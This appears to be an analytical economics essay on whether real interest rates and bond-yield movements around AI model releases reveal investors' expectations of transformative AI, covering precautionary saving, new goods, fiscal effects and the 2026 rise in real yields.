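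### How much uncertainty would cancel the growth effect

In the formula for the real rate, a rise of Δg in expected growth adds θΔg, while the uncertainty term subtracts ½θ²σ². The two effects cancel when the variance, σ², rises by 2Δg/θ. The table starts from growth of 2% with a standard deviation of two percentage points and shows the standard deviation that would leave the rate unchanged. The last column covers uncertainty about the long-run growth rate.

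| Expected growth rises to | Yearly growth, θ = 1 | Yearly growth, θ = 2 | Yearly growth, θ = 3 | Long-run growth, 30-year bond, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 points | 17 points | 14 points | 3 points |
| 10% | 40 points | 28 points | 23 points | 5 points |
| 30% | 75 points | 53 points | 43 points | 10 points |

Ordinary year-to-year ups and downs are far too small to do this. The uncertainty in the last column looks more realistic, since somebody who expects 10% growth could easily be wrong by five points. But a bell curve that wide includes futures in which households become much poorer, and those futures account for most of the bond's price because households value a dollar most when they are poor. If uncertainty exactly cancels a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10%, the bond gets most of its value from futures in which consumption shrinks by around 6% a year, falling to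 about a sixth of its current level after thirty years.

Uncertainty about AI can therefore push the real rate below its level without AI only if investors think AI could leave them worse off. In their November 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues distinguish news that can only make people richer, which always raises the real rate, from news that could make them richer or poorer, which may lower it. An investor unsure whether growth will be 5% or 30% should still demand a higher rate than one who is sure it will be 2%.

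### Ruin that people survive

Unlike extinction, a disaster that leaves survivors poorer can lower the real rate. In the next table, ρ is 1%, θ is 2 and consumption would otherwise grow by 2%. Each disaster has a 1% chance of happening within the year. For the rate to fall, the borrower must still repay the share of its debt shown in the last column if the disaster happens.

| Disaster | One-year real rate | Repayment needed |
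|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | |
| Everyone dies | 6.0% | |
| Consumption falls by a quarter | 4.2% | more than 56% |
| Consumption falls by half | 2.0% | more than 25% |
| Consumption falls by three quarters | −9.0% | more than 6% |

If people feared a disaster that halved their consumption and expected the government to repay only a tenth of its debt afterwards, they would demand a higher rate on government bonds. If they expected full repayment, the same fear would lower the rate by making them save more, which can easily offset the rise caused by fear of extinction. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that either kills everyone or halves consumption. The rate would stay at 5% even if three out of four such catastrophes killed everyone.

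The same figures apply if each household separately has a 1% chance of losing half its consumption and cannot insure against the loss. If households could share the losses, each would lose only 0.5% of its consumption, and the rate would be about 4% instead of 2%.

Chow and colleagues address personal risk with the model mentioned earlier, in which growth still raises the real rate. That model assumes that personal risk is unrelated to the state of the economy. In a more general model, the effect of growth also depends on how closely the keenest savers' income follows everyone else's, but higher expected consumption still raises the rate, all else equal. This answer is weak for AI because AI could bring faster growth and a greater risk of personal ruin at the same time.

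The investment manager PIMCO thinks AI may lower neutral rates over the medium term, partly through precautionary saving, even as it raises the economy's growth potential. This forecast doesn't establish that households are already saving more.

### Insuring against a singularity

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models investors who fear a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that makes them poorer. In the model's baseline, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share, leaving that investor 25% poorer. The gains go to people who own private stakes in AI companies, and the typical investor cannot buy those stakes. AI agents produced nearly all of the paper from an outline and a set of tests written by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board.

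The paper prices shares and gives no safe interest rate, but its equations imply one. With no chance of a singularity, the safe rate is 12.8%. This is unrealistically high, mainly because θ is 4, so changes in the rate are more informative than its level. A 1% yearly chance of a singularity lowers the rate to 10.4%. The rate would rise instead only if more than about two thirds of singularities ended in extinction.

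A larger singularity has a stronger effect. In one of the paper's examples, a singularity makes total consumption ten times as large but halves the typical investor's consumption. If it has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and 5% of such singularities end in extinction, expected growth in total consumption rises from 2% to about 6% a year, but the safe rate falls from 12.8% to 5.3%.

Expected redistribution would reverse the result. If the government taxed the AI owners' consumption at 30% after the larger singularity and wasted 27% of the proceeds, the typical investor would still consume 3.5 times as much as before. The safe rate would then be 13.3%, slightly higher than with no singularity.

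AI shares are unusually valuable in this model because their dividends rise when the investor becomes poorer. If the baseline singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. In a year without a singularity, AI shares return 5.8% and the others return 9.7%. Wachter and Wachter's model gives the opposite result because its shares do best when households are already rich.

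Precautionary saving may therefore make AI cheaper to finance or leave its cost unchanged, depending on what AI assets would be worth after a disaster. In the earlier example with a 1% chance that consumption halves, the safe rate falls from 5% to 2%. A data centre that would keep its value after the disaster also has to return only 2% on average, while one that would become worthless still has to return 5%, the same as without the disaster risk. People would finance AI cheaply if they feared losing their jobs to successful AI, but not if they feared a crash in the AI industry. The safe rate falls in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether the brake on AI investment has eased.

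Chen also claims that very cautious investors would rather block AI than face a risk they cannot insure, but warns in the paper's preface that this proposition is incorrect as written and holds only if there is no extinction risk.

### When growth brings new things to buy

In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. After the first few, another horse adds little to anyone's well-being, and no number of horses would make up for the lack of modern medicine. An extra coin would be worth little to somebody with a thousand horses, but much more if it could buy medicine.

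Nicholas Decker applied this idea to AI in the January 2025 Marginal Revolution post that objects to treating growth as one thing. Growth lets people buy more of what already exists, as well as things they could not buy before. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI mainly improves what money can buy, a dollar may be worth more in the future than it is now, and people would save more to spend later. Decker concludes that falling interest rates and heavy saving could be signs that AGI is arriving.

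Trammell's version gives an exact condition. People spread their spending evenly over all the products available, and get less and less from each extra unit of any one of them. The value of an extra dollar then depends on consumption per product, so the Ramsey rule becomes:

r = ρ + θ × (growth of consumption − growth of the product range)

If consumption and the range of products grow at the same speed, people consume more products but the same amount of each, and expected growth has no effect on the real rate. With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, consumption growth of 10% a year implies a real rate of 21% if no new products appear, 11% if the range grows by 5% a year, and 1% if it grows by 10%. If the range grew faster than consumption, the rate would fall below ρ.

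Only products that meet a new kind of need add to the range of goods. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not, because people could already have bought two loaves. Growth of 30% a year would therefore leave the real interest rate unchanged only if the number of different kinds of product doubled about every 2.3 years. It is hard to believe that this could continue for long, although new products could easily keep a much smaller acceleration in growth from raising the rate.

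New products might also explain why real rates are so low when many estimates of θ are high. With θ at 3, ρ at 1% and consumption growth of 2%, the ordinary Ramsey rule gives a rate of 7%. If the product range also grows by 1.8% a year, the rate falls to 1.6%, which matches the American 30-year real rate at the end of 2022. But rates would still rise in a boom that brought only more of the same products. If consumption growth rose to 10% while the range kept growing at 1.8%, the rate would rise to about 26%.

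Trammell similarly argues, in the abstract of a 2023 paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), that people can tire quickly of today's goods and still save a lot for future ones. In *New goods and asset prices*, Scanlon (2019) finds that growth in the number of product groups lowers the safe rate. He also finds that unpredictable growth in brands and quality makes consumption riskier, so shareholders want a larger premium over the safe rate. Companies that finance data centres by selling shares might then gain less than the fall in the safe rate suggests.

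In *When GDP Misleads*, a set of preliminary slides, Trammell and Jones (2026) estimate that the value of an extra dollar in the United States, adjusted for prices, rose by about 0.1% a year between 1940 and 2024. With consumption growing at 2% a year and θ at 2, it should have fallen by about 4% a year. New goods could explain the difference, but so could anything else that kept interest rates low, such as precautionary saving, because Trammell and Jones calculate the value of a dollar from interest rates.

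The slides also show how new products can lower measured growth. In the example, an economy at first produces only food, and its productivity rises by 5% a year. Then the string quartet is invented, and productivity in music rises by only 1% a year. As people spend more of their income on music, measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though they are better off than if they could buy only food. Trammell explains in a 2026 essay that this happens because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. AI that mainly invented new products might therefore never produce the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI.

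Longer life may be the most important new product. In the comments on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader expects AI to make money more valuable by letting people buy extra years of life. If each extra year cost $100,000, no matter how many a person had already bought, a dollar would buy even a billionaire about five minutes of life. Another reader replies that much depends on how much more the second extra century costs than the first.

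The same discussion also offers a more moderate view, that new products have in the past "mitigated but not overturned" the tendency for an extra dollar to matter less as people get richer. If so, most investors who expect AI to make them rich would still expect an extra dollar to matter less to them then, and low rates remain evidence that few investors expect to get rich from AI soon. This view seems right for explosive growth, given how quickly new products would have to appear to offset the effect of rising wealth.

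Chow and colleagues accept in their November 2023 draft that new products could keep an extra dollar valuable, in which case growth would not raise the real interest rate. The risk of extinction would still raise it, because people might not be alive to buy those products.

If new products do keep money valuable, they also release the brake on investment, because people no longer want to consume more before the boom. In the earlier economy where capital was the only input and returned 30%, households with θ at 2 and ρ at 2% invested 60% of output, and the economy grew by 14% a year. If the product range grew by 5% a year, they would invest 72.5%, and growth would rise to 19%. The real rate would be 30% in both cases, so the difference would not show up in bond yields.

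### Keeping up with other people

People may also keep wanting more money as they get richer because their standards rise. In his talk, Trammell gives two reasons for this. Somebody who suddenly became three times richer might not know what to do with more money, but somebody who gets there over decades will have acquired expensive habits. Their neighbours will also have become three times richer, so the competition between them will continue.

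According to Chow and colleagues, expected growth still raises the real rate when people compare their consumption with their own past consumption. They accept that the effect disappears in the extreme case where people care only about the difference between their consumption and the average. A boom that made everyone equally richer would leave that difference unchanged, so nobody would have a reason to save less. Extinction risk would still raise the rate, and so would growth if people cared at all about their own consumption.

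The exception is even narrower than this suggests. Suppose people value only their consumption above 90% of the average. If everyone's consumption doubles from 100 to 200, the part above that standard also doubles, from 10 to 20. An extra dollar loses value exactly as fast as it would if people made no comparisons, so the real rate still rises by θ points for each point of growth.

The real rate also depends on how people compare themselves with others. If they care about being 10% ahead of the average rather than $10,000 ahead, a dollar buys half as much advantage when average consumption doubles. The real rate is then ρ + g, whatever θ is, even if people care only about their relative position. Measuring status in percentages seems more natural in a boom, since a lead of $10,000 would mean little among millionaires.

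Standards that adjust slowly can make the rate rise more at first. If the standard is 90% of last year's average consumption and growth jumps from 2% to 10%, the part of consumption above the standard grows by 70% in the first year. With θ at 1 and no impatience, the one-year rate would be about 70%, before falling back to 10%. Real households would spend earlier to avoid this jump, which would strengthen the brake on investment. Habits are therefore a weak explanation for low rates unless people care only about the dollar gap between their consumption and the standard, which is unlikely.

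### Households that do not look ahead

Real interest rates don't react to a coming boom or extinction if nobody in the economy expects it. Chow and colleagues accept this but argue that rates will react as long as traders in financial markets look ahead. They cite a model by Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron (2022) in which traders look ahead but consumers don't.

Suppose households notice a boom only once it has begun. The short-term real rate is 3% now, and there is a 20% chance that it will jump to 31% in year 15. A trader can buy a 30-year bond or lend for one year at a time. If traders want no extra return for taking risk, they will buy the bond only if it yields about 3.7%, the same as in the earlier example in which households saw the possible boom coming.

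This answer depends on short-term rates rising once the boom arrives. If households never noticed they were getting richer, they would keep lending at low rates, and traders would have no rise to anticipate unless companies' demand for funds pushed rates up.

Short-sighted households would also remove the brake on investment before the boom. They would go on saving as usual, so companies would have as much to invest in total as if nobody had heard of AI. The higher long-term yield would shift some of that investment from buildings to assets that wear out quickly, such as chips. If traders were forward-looking, bond yields could therefore correctly signal a boom that households were doing nothing to slow.

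## Bond yields around AI model releases

If traders look ahead, bond yields should move when they learn something new about AI. These movements can be informative even though nobody knows what yields would be without AI. Population ageing and government debt change little in a few weeks, so a consistent movement around AI news is more likely to come from AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the release of new AI models, mostly when the release led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. The Ramsey rule predicts that yields should rise if faster AI progress means faster growth for everyone.

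### Thirty releases

The July 2026 version of their study covers major releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI between 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. These four laboratories most often had a model near the top of Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The study includes 30 release dates, 16 of them in 2025.

Some people learn about a model before its release. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week early. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measure the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it. They repeat this with 30 trading days, or about six weeks, on either side.

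Windows this long overlap, so a single day might come two days before one release and ten days after another. The study's main regression treats the change in yields on that day as the sum of the usual effect two days before a release and the usual effect ten days after one. This separates the effects of the releases properly only if all releases affect yields in the same way.

To estimate how often chance alone would produce such movements, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random "placebo" dates, each with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real releases. This test assumes that releases fall at random within a year, but one laboratory may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. A second test keeps the real release dates and shifts the whole yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for clusters of releases, but it needs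 many days of data after each release, so it excludes releases after 7 July 2025.

### The fall in yields

In a simple average across AI model releases, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. In the regression, the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the decline.

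Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will be announced. To count, a single system has to pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on several tests of knowledge. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the median forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The table gives the probability of seeing yield movements at least as large by chance, corrected for testing twelve different yields.

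| Releases | Placebo dates, 15 days | Placebo dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all releases together is modest. The smaller placebo figure is 0.078 after doubling to account for having tried two windows. The evidence for the 17 releases is stronger, with a figure of 0.014 after the same adjustment.

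In the shorter window, yields tended to fall more around releases that brought forecasts forward more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for 10-year TIPS. The correlation is only 0.22 in the 30-day window, which could easily be chance.

A fall of 0.1 percentage points would lower the yearly cost of using a chip from about 23% of its price to 22.9%, so the falls have almost no direct effect on compute spending. They matter because they might reflect investors' expectations.

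### From yields to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi use a model with a representative household to convert the falls in yields into changes in belief. They start with the real rates that TIPS imply for years more than a decade away, because AI may take time to affect growth.

In their model, a lasting change in expected growth or a change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) moves the implied rate by the same amount at every distant horizon. A change in uncertainty about long-run growth moves rates more for later years. Around releases, the implied rates fell by 0.098 percentage points more than around an average date, and by about the same amount at each horizon. Changes in uncertainty therefore seem to have played little part.

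From the Ramsey rule with extreme outcomes added, we get:

−0.098 = change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome + θ × change in expected growth

If only expected growth changed and θ is 2, expected growth fell by 0.049 percentage points per release. If only the chance of an extreme outcome changed, that chance fell by 0.098 points. The two could also have moved in opposite directions. If a release lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 0.2 points, expected growth could have risen by about 0.05 points and yields would still have fallen by the observed amount.

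Multiplying these figures by 30 releases gives 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk. Andrews and Farboodi find changes this large surprising. They look at other explanations for that reason and because the model's assumptions are unrealistic.

The totals are hard to believe on either reading. If investors in 2022 expected consumption to grow by 2% a year, they would now expect only about 0.5%, after three years in which AI improved quickly. If the totals instead reflect a fall in the perceived chance of an extreme outcome, investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, because a probability can't fall below zero. That compounds to 59% over thirty years. Long-term real rates were about 1.6% at the end of 2022, so without that chance they would have been about −1.3%.

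Multiplying by 30 also exaggerates the total, because the conversion uses simple averages over 30-day windows that overlap. Together the windows contain about 1,800 daily changes in yields, but the whole period has just over 800 trading days, so the average day is counted more than twice. A rough correction would lower the totals to about 0.7 points of growth or 1.3 points of yearly risk. Those would still be large changes in investors' expectations over three years.

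### How the 2025 versions differed

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 by laboratories including China's DeepSeek. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 points on average in the 15-day window. They concluded that the releases had made investors expect less growth, think extreme outcomes less likely, or both. The implied yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.132 points per release. By September 2025 they had raised this estimate to 0.208 points, and the 2026 estimate is less than half of that.

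MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* presented the falls in yields as a possible sign that investors doubt AI will do much for living standards. The article also mentions falling bond prices, but prices rise when yields fall. The more cautious 2026 version says that investors appear to take transformative AI seriously, but that the data are not enough to tell whether they expect more growth from it or less.

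In the first version, Andrews and Farboodi also found that yields moved by ordinary amounts around releases and that only the direction of the movements was unusual. This poses a problem for any explanation based on AI news, because if releases gave traders unusually important information, yields should have moved more than usual in one direction or the other.

### Open-weight and closed-weight models

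Nearly all the models in these samples are closed-weight, so customers can use them only through the company that owns them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download, change and run it. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 24 closed-weight and 23 open-weight releases, adding models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The table shows the change in yields, relative to the trend, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it.

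| Bond | Closed-weight releases | Open-weight releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury | −0.13 to −0.18 points | +0.11 to +0.15 points | 0.27 to 0.30 points |
| 30-year TIPS | −0.07 to −0.10 points | +0.07 to +0.09 points | 0.15 to 0.18 points |

The fall in yields around closed releases and the difference between closed and open releases are the best-supported results. The rise around open releases is harder to distinguish from the trend in some of Björkegren's tests, and both movements are weaker for TIPS. Across all 47 releases, the effect is close to zero. The totals would then no longer be implausible, since the rises would have cancelled most of the falls.

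Capability and country of origin do not explain why yields moved differently around open and closed releases, although open-weight models tend to be less capable and many come from China. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yield movements by a model's Arena score or its distance from the best model at the time, or between Chinese and other open-weight models. Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around open and closed releases.

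He suggests that open-weight models might lead many ordinary companies to borrow to adapt them, which would raise rates. Investors may also expect the gains from open models to spread more widely than those from closed models, which would go to a few companies. This second idea fits Maresca's 2026 model, in which the safe rate falls because bond buyers don't share in the boom. If open-weight models made bond buyers richer too, the Ramsey rule would apply to them again and yields would rise.

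However, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and releases that pushed it back, whereas this is the most important division in Andrews and Farboodi's results. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that brought the date forward, but the result was less significant.

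Closed and open-weight releases also come close together. Anthropic released Claude 2, a closed model, on 11 July 2023, and Meta released the open-weight Llama 2 a week later. The 15-day windows around them share most of their days, so the regression has to separate their effects using small differences in timing, which is hard with 47 releases in under three years.

### Safer government debt

Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that yields should fall when investors expect more growth, because growth makes government debt safer. The government's future surpluses (tax revenue minus all spending except interest) ultimately back the debt, and faster growth raises revenue much more than spending.

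They rely on estimates from the Congressional Budget Office. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Medicare and Medicaid spending depends mainly on how many people are old enough or poor enough to qualify. Social Security pensions depend on wages when a person retires, but afterwards rise only with prices, so faster growth takes decades to affect pension spending fully.

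The next table gives their estimates of the value that faster growth would add to the debt, now worth about $32 trillion. In the last column, the real interest rate rises as much as growth does, which makes future surpluses worth less today.

| Extra yearly growth | Gain if interest rates stay the same | Gain if interest rates rise with growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $2.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
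| 0.5 points | $13.3 trillion | $6.5 trillion |

With the extra half point, debt would reach about 124% of GDP by 2055 instead of 172%. The gain of $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the debt's value, and Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that yields would have to fall by about 0.7 points to match it. (A technical note at the end of the same article gives 1.01 points.)

This account is attractive because it requires only small changes in belief. The reported fall in the 10-year yield averaged 0.09 points per release across 17 releases. At the estimated 0.7 points for each extra tenth of a point of growth, a release would need to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 points. The total over 17 releases would be roughly 0.2 points, which is an ordinary amount of optimism about a new technology.

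The result depends on θ, the strength of consumption smoothing. If the real rate rises one for one with growth, as it would with θ at 1, about half of the gain disappears. With θ at 2, the rate would rise twice as much, and a rough extrapolation from the table's first row leaves a gain of only about $0.1 trillion. The average slope of 0.53 that Chow and colleagues found across countries would leave about $1.9 trillion. So the fiscal effect can outweigh the growth effect only if real rates respond weakly to growth.

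Congress might also use the money to cut taxes. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s, and that a windfall creates much more pressure to cut taxes than a shortfall creates to raise them.

Andrews and Farboodi tested the idea with credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default. If AI news made the US government less likely to default, this insurance should become cheaper. Five-year Treasury yields fell around releases, but the price of five-year insurance mostly followed its usual path, apart from some unusual movements early in the window. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields is also evidence against the idea. It should widen when Treasuries become safer and companies don't, but it didn't change significantly around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, and it widened around the 13 that pushed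 them back.

This evidence counts against a lower risk of outright default as the explanation, but a government can also reduce its debts through inflation, which default insurance doesn't cover. Lustig, Kung and Paron attribute the 1.01-point fall to lower expected inflation (0.39 points), a smaller term premium (0.44) and investors' greater willingness to pay for the convenience of Treasuries (0.17). Lower expected inflation can't explain why TIPS yields fell. Greater willingness to pay for convenience should have widened the gap between corporate and Treasury yields, although perhaps by too little to notice. The smaller term premium is the most plausible part of their account, but it is hard to distinguish from a fall in the real rates investors expect.

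### Good news and bad news

Yields hardly moved around the 13 releases that pushed forecasts back. If yields fall when AI progresses faster than expected, they should rise when it progresses more slowly, so an explanation also has to account for why they didn't.

| Explanation | Yields after good AI news | Yields after bad AI news |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects to be richer | Rise | Fall |
| Companies want to invest more | Rise | Fall |
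| Faster AI lowers expected growth or the chance of extreme outcomes | Fall | Rise |
| AI's gains bypass the people who buy bonds (Maresca) | Fall | Rise |
| AI enriches owners who save more (Caballero) | Fall | Rise |
| Growth makes government debt safer | Fall | Rise |
| Observed | Fall | Hardly move |

The first two explanations wrongly predict how yields respond even to good news. A variant of the investment explanation does better. Companies that expect much better technology soon may put off projects they can't reverse, which temporarily lowers the demand for funds. But then bad news should end the wait and raise yields.

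The saving in Caballero's model comes from owners whose wealth has grown, so good AI news should raise share prices as well as lower yields. If people buy AI shares as insurance against a disaster, the prices of those shares should also rise. Around the releases, the S&P 500 and Nvidia, the chip maker, mostly followed their usual paths. This is weak evidence against both ideas, because Nvidia's share price moves so much that a modest effect would be hard to see.

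In Lustig, Kung and Paron's calculations, an extra percentage point of growth raises the value of the debt by 108%, while a point less lowers it by 87%. This difference shrinks as the news gets smaller. A smooth curve through the two figures implies that for a change of 0.01 points, about what a release would need to cause, the gain is only about 0.2% larger than the loss, which is too small to explain why good news matters more.

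Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 releases that pushed the forecast back were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the 17 that brought the first forecast forward. If yields respond to this broader kind of optimism, they should have fallen around the 13 releases too, by a little over a third as much as around the 17. With so few releases, a fall that small would be hard to detect.

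This is the best answer so far because it works with any explanation in which good news lowers yields. But it rests on very little data. The probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had almost no room to rise after that, so the averages come almost entirely from a few early releases.

The puzzle may also be smaller than it seems. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 2022–23, 2024 and 2025 separately and found that yields fell in all three periods around the releases that brought forecasts forward. Around the other releases, yields fell in some periods and rose in others. An average near zero could therefore hide real responses in both directions, or just noise.

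### What thirty releases can establish

Three releases fell between 3 November and 6 December 2023, so any large movement in yields during those weeks counts towards all three. The overlap is worse in 2025, when every trading day was within 30 trading days of a release, leaving no ordinary days for comparison. The 15-day results are therefore more informative, though they miss more of what traders learned early.

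Other news could have moved yields by coincidence. GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors were rushing into safe bonds. The finding that yields fell holds without that date or any other single date. When Andrews and Farboodi dropped two or three dates at a time, yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, but some combinations made the result statistically insignificant.

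They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and drew placebo dates from Fed meetings, technology conferences, economic reports and Treasury auctions. For the 17 releases, the falls in long-term yields remained significant in all these tests. It is therefore unlikely that yields fell because the releases coincided with one type of regular event, but in a sample this small the result could still be due to chance.

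Even the release dates involve judgement. The first version of the study used 28 March 2024 for xAI's Grok 1.5 and 11 December 2024 for Google's Gemini 2.0. The 2026 version uses 15 May 2024 for Grok 1.5 and 30 January 2025 for the first Gemini 2.0 model on its list. For both models, the 15-day windows around the old and new dates don't overlap. Both choices are defensible, since companies often announce a model, offer it to some customers and open it to everyone at different times. But a trader can learn from a release only once, and we can't tell from the study on which of those dates that happened.

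## The rise in real interest rates in 2026 and the part AI plays in it

Long-term real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues published their essay in January 2023, when 30-year TIPS yielded 1.4%. On 12 November 2026, 30-year TIPS yielded 3.24%, 20-year TIPS 3.11% and 10-year TIPS 2.86%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The 10-year yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

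The older figures in the following table are averages of monthly data from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, both from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's online database.

| Period | 10-year TIPS | 30-year TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 2.1% | no new issues |
| 2010–2019 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| January 2023 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
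| December 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 12 November 2026 | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Real yields like these were normal around 2000. The 10-year real yield peaked at 4.41% in January 2000, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German investment site Aktiencheck. A 30-year issue sold at a real yield of 3.465% in October 2001, shortly before the Treasury stopped offering that maturity for more than eight years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). So a 30-year real yield of just over 3% needs no unusual explanation, although the 2000 peak came during the internet boom, when many investors expected faster growth.

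The rise since January 2023 came in two stages. The 30-year yield climbed to 2.5% by October 2023, fell back, and was at 2.5% again in January 2025. It then stayed between 2.3% and 2.7% for more than a year before climbing again in the spring of 2026. Spending by the five largest investors in data centres almost doubled in 2025, from about $200 billion to $381 billion. If their demand for funds were the main force behind long-term rates, its effect should have been visible that year. The flat yield makes this demand less convincing as a full explanation but doesn't rule it out, because investors may have seen the spending coming and housing investment was falling at the same time.

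### The neutral rate and the Fed's rate

The New York Fed estimated the neutral rate at 1.65% for the second quarter of 2026. Rachel's estimate for the advanced economies as a group is lower, at about 0.6% in 2025, with a plausible range of zero to 1.2%. That estimate assumes that only ageing, slow growth and the other familiar trends matter.

Estimates of the change since 2020 agree more closely than estimates of the level. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, the neutral rate implied by the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters fell by just over two percentage points before the pandemic and rose by one point between 2020 and 2025. Fed officials' long-run forecasts changed similarly. Del Negro, Elbarmi and Pham (2026) estimate that the US rate rose by a little more than one point, a statistically significant increase.

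The Fed's current rate isn't high compared with these estimates. In November it averaged 3.88% in nominal terms. Ordinary 10-year Treasuries yielded 2.2 points more than TIPS, which is roughly the yearly inflation bond buyers expect. Subtracting that gives a real short-term rate of about 1.6%, while subtracting October's core inflation of 3.3% gives 0.6%. Either way, the Fed was hardly holding the economy back by the New York Fed's measure.

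This makes a 30-year real yield of 3.24% harder to explain. Investors must either expect real short-term rates to average well above today's level or want a large premium for holding long bonds. A possible AI boom would be a reason to expect higher short rates later, but so would heavy government borrowing, and the size of the premium is unknown.

### Inflation and the Fed's response

*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed in September, by comparing ordinary bonds with TIPS, that most of the rise in 10-year Treasury yields since late February is a rise in real yields. Tipswatch nevertheless attributes the increase mainly to an inflation shock. TIPS compensate their owners for inflation, but inflation can still raise their yields through the Fed's response. When prices rise too fast, the Fed raises its nominal rate by more than the increase in expected inflation. This raises the real return on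 short-term lending, so investors want a higher real yield to buy 10-year TIPS instead.

The Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point between August and November. By the end of November traders expected another increase on 9 December and three by the middle of 2027, according to *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), another Aktiencheck article. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee is a group of private financiers that advises the government on its borrowing. Its *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* attributes the rise in rates since early August to several causes, including stronger economic activity and the financing it needs, disruptions to energy supply, and the Fed's first increase and projections. Some of that financing may well be for data centres. The economy also grew at a rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, which would push up rates in any business cycle.

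A temporary tightening can't account for all of this rise, however. If investors came to expect real short-term rates to be one percentage point higher for three years and then return to normal, the 10-year yield would rise by 0.3 points and the 30-year yield by 0.1 points. The actual 10-year yield rose by 0.7 points between June, when it averaged 2.18% according to FRED, and 12 November. The 30-year yield rose by 0.5 points from its May average. So the Fed's tightening explains perhaps half of the increase at ten years and a fifth at thirty, unless investors expect it to last much longer than usual.

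Fear of inflation is unlikely to explain the rest of the rise. If investors were more worried about inflation, they would demand extra yield on ordinary Treasuries, which don't protect them from it, and the gap between yields on ordinary and inflation-indexed Treasuries (TIPS) would widen. At the 10-year TIPS auction on 19 November, the gap was 2.15 percentage points, the smallest at any such auction since January 2021.

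That small gap may also mean that TIPS yields exaggerate the real rate. David Enna, who writes Tipswatch, called 2.15% "highly unlikely" as a forecast of inflation and attributed it to that week's turbulent markets, according to *US-Anleihen*. When markets are strained, the liquidity premium in TIPS yields can grow even if nobody's view of the economy changes. This happened on a large scale in 2008, when the 10-year TIPS yield rose from 1.6% in July to 2.9% in November, about where it is now, while the economy was collapsing. Nothing that severe happened in November 2026, but the 10-year yield rose 0.23 points in the four trading days to 12 November. Views about AI don't plausibly change that quickly without conspicuous news.

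### Whether the pattern across maturities points to AI

The 10-year yield rose slightly more than the 30-year yield. If investors had merely begun to expect a boom in the 2040s, the 30-year yield would have risen and the 10-year yield would have stayed about where it was. The 20-year yield averaged 2.53% in June, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* in the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive, and had risen by 0.6 points by 12 November. Together, the 10-year and 20-year yields imply that the expected real rate rose by 0.7 points for the first decade and 0.5 points for the second.

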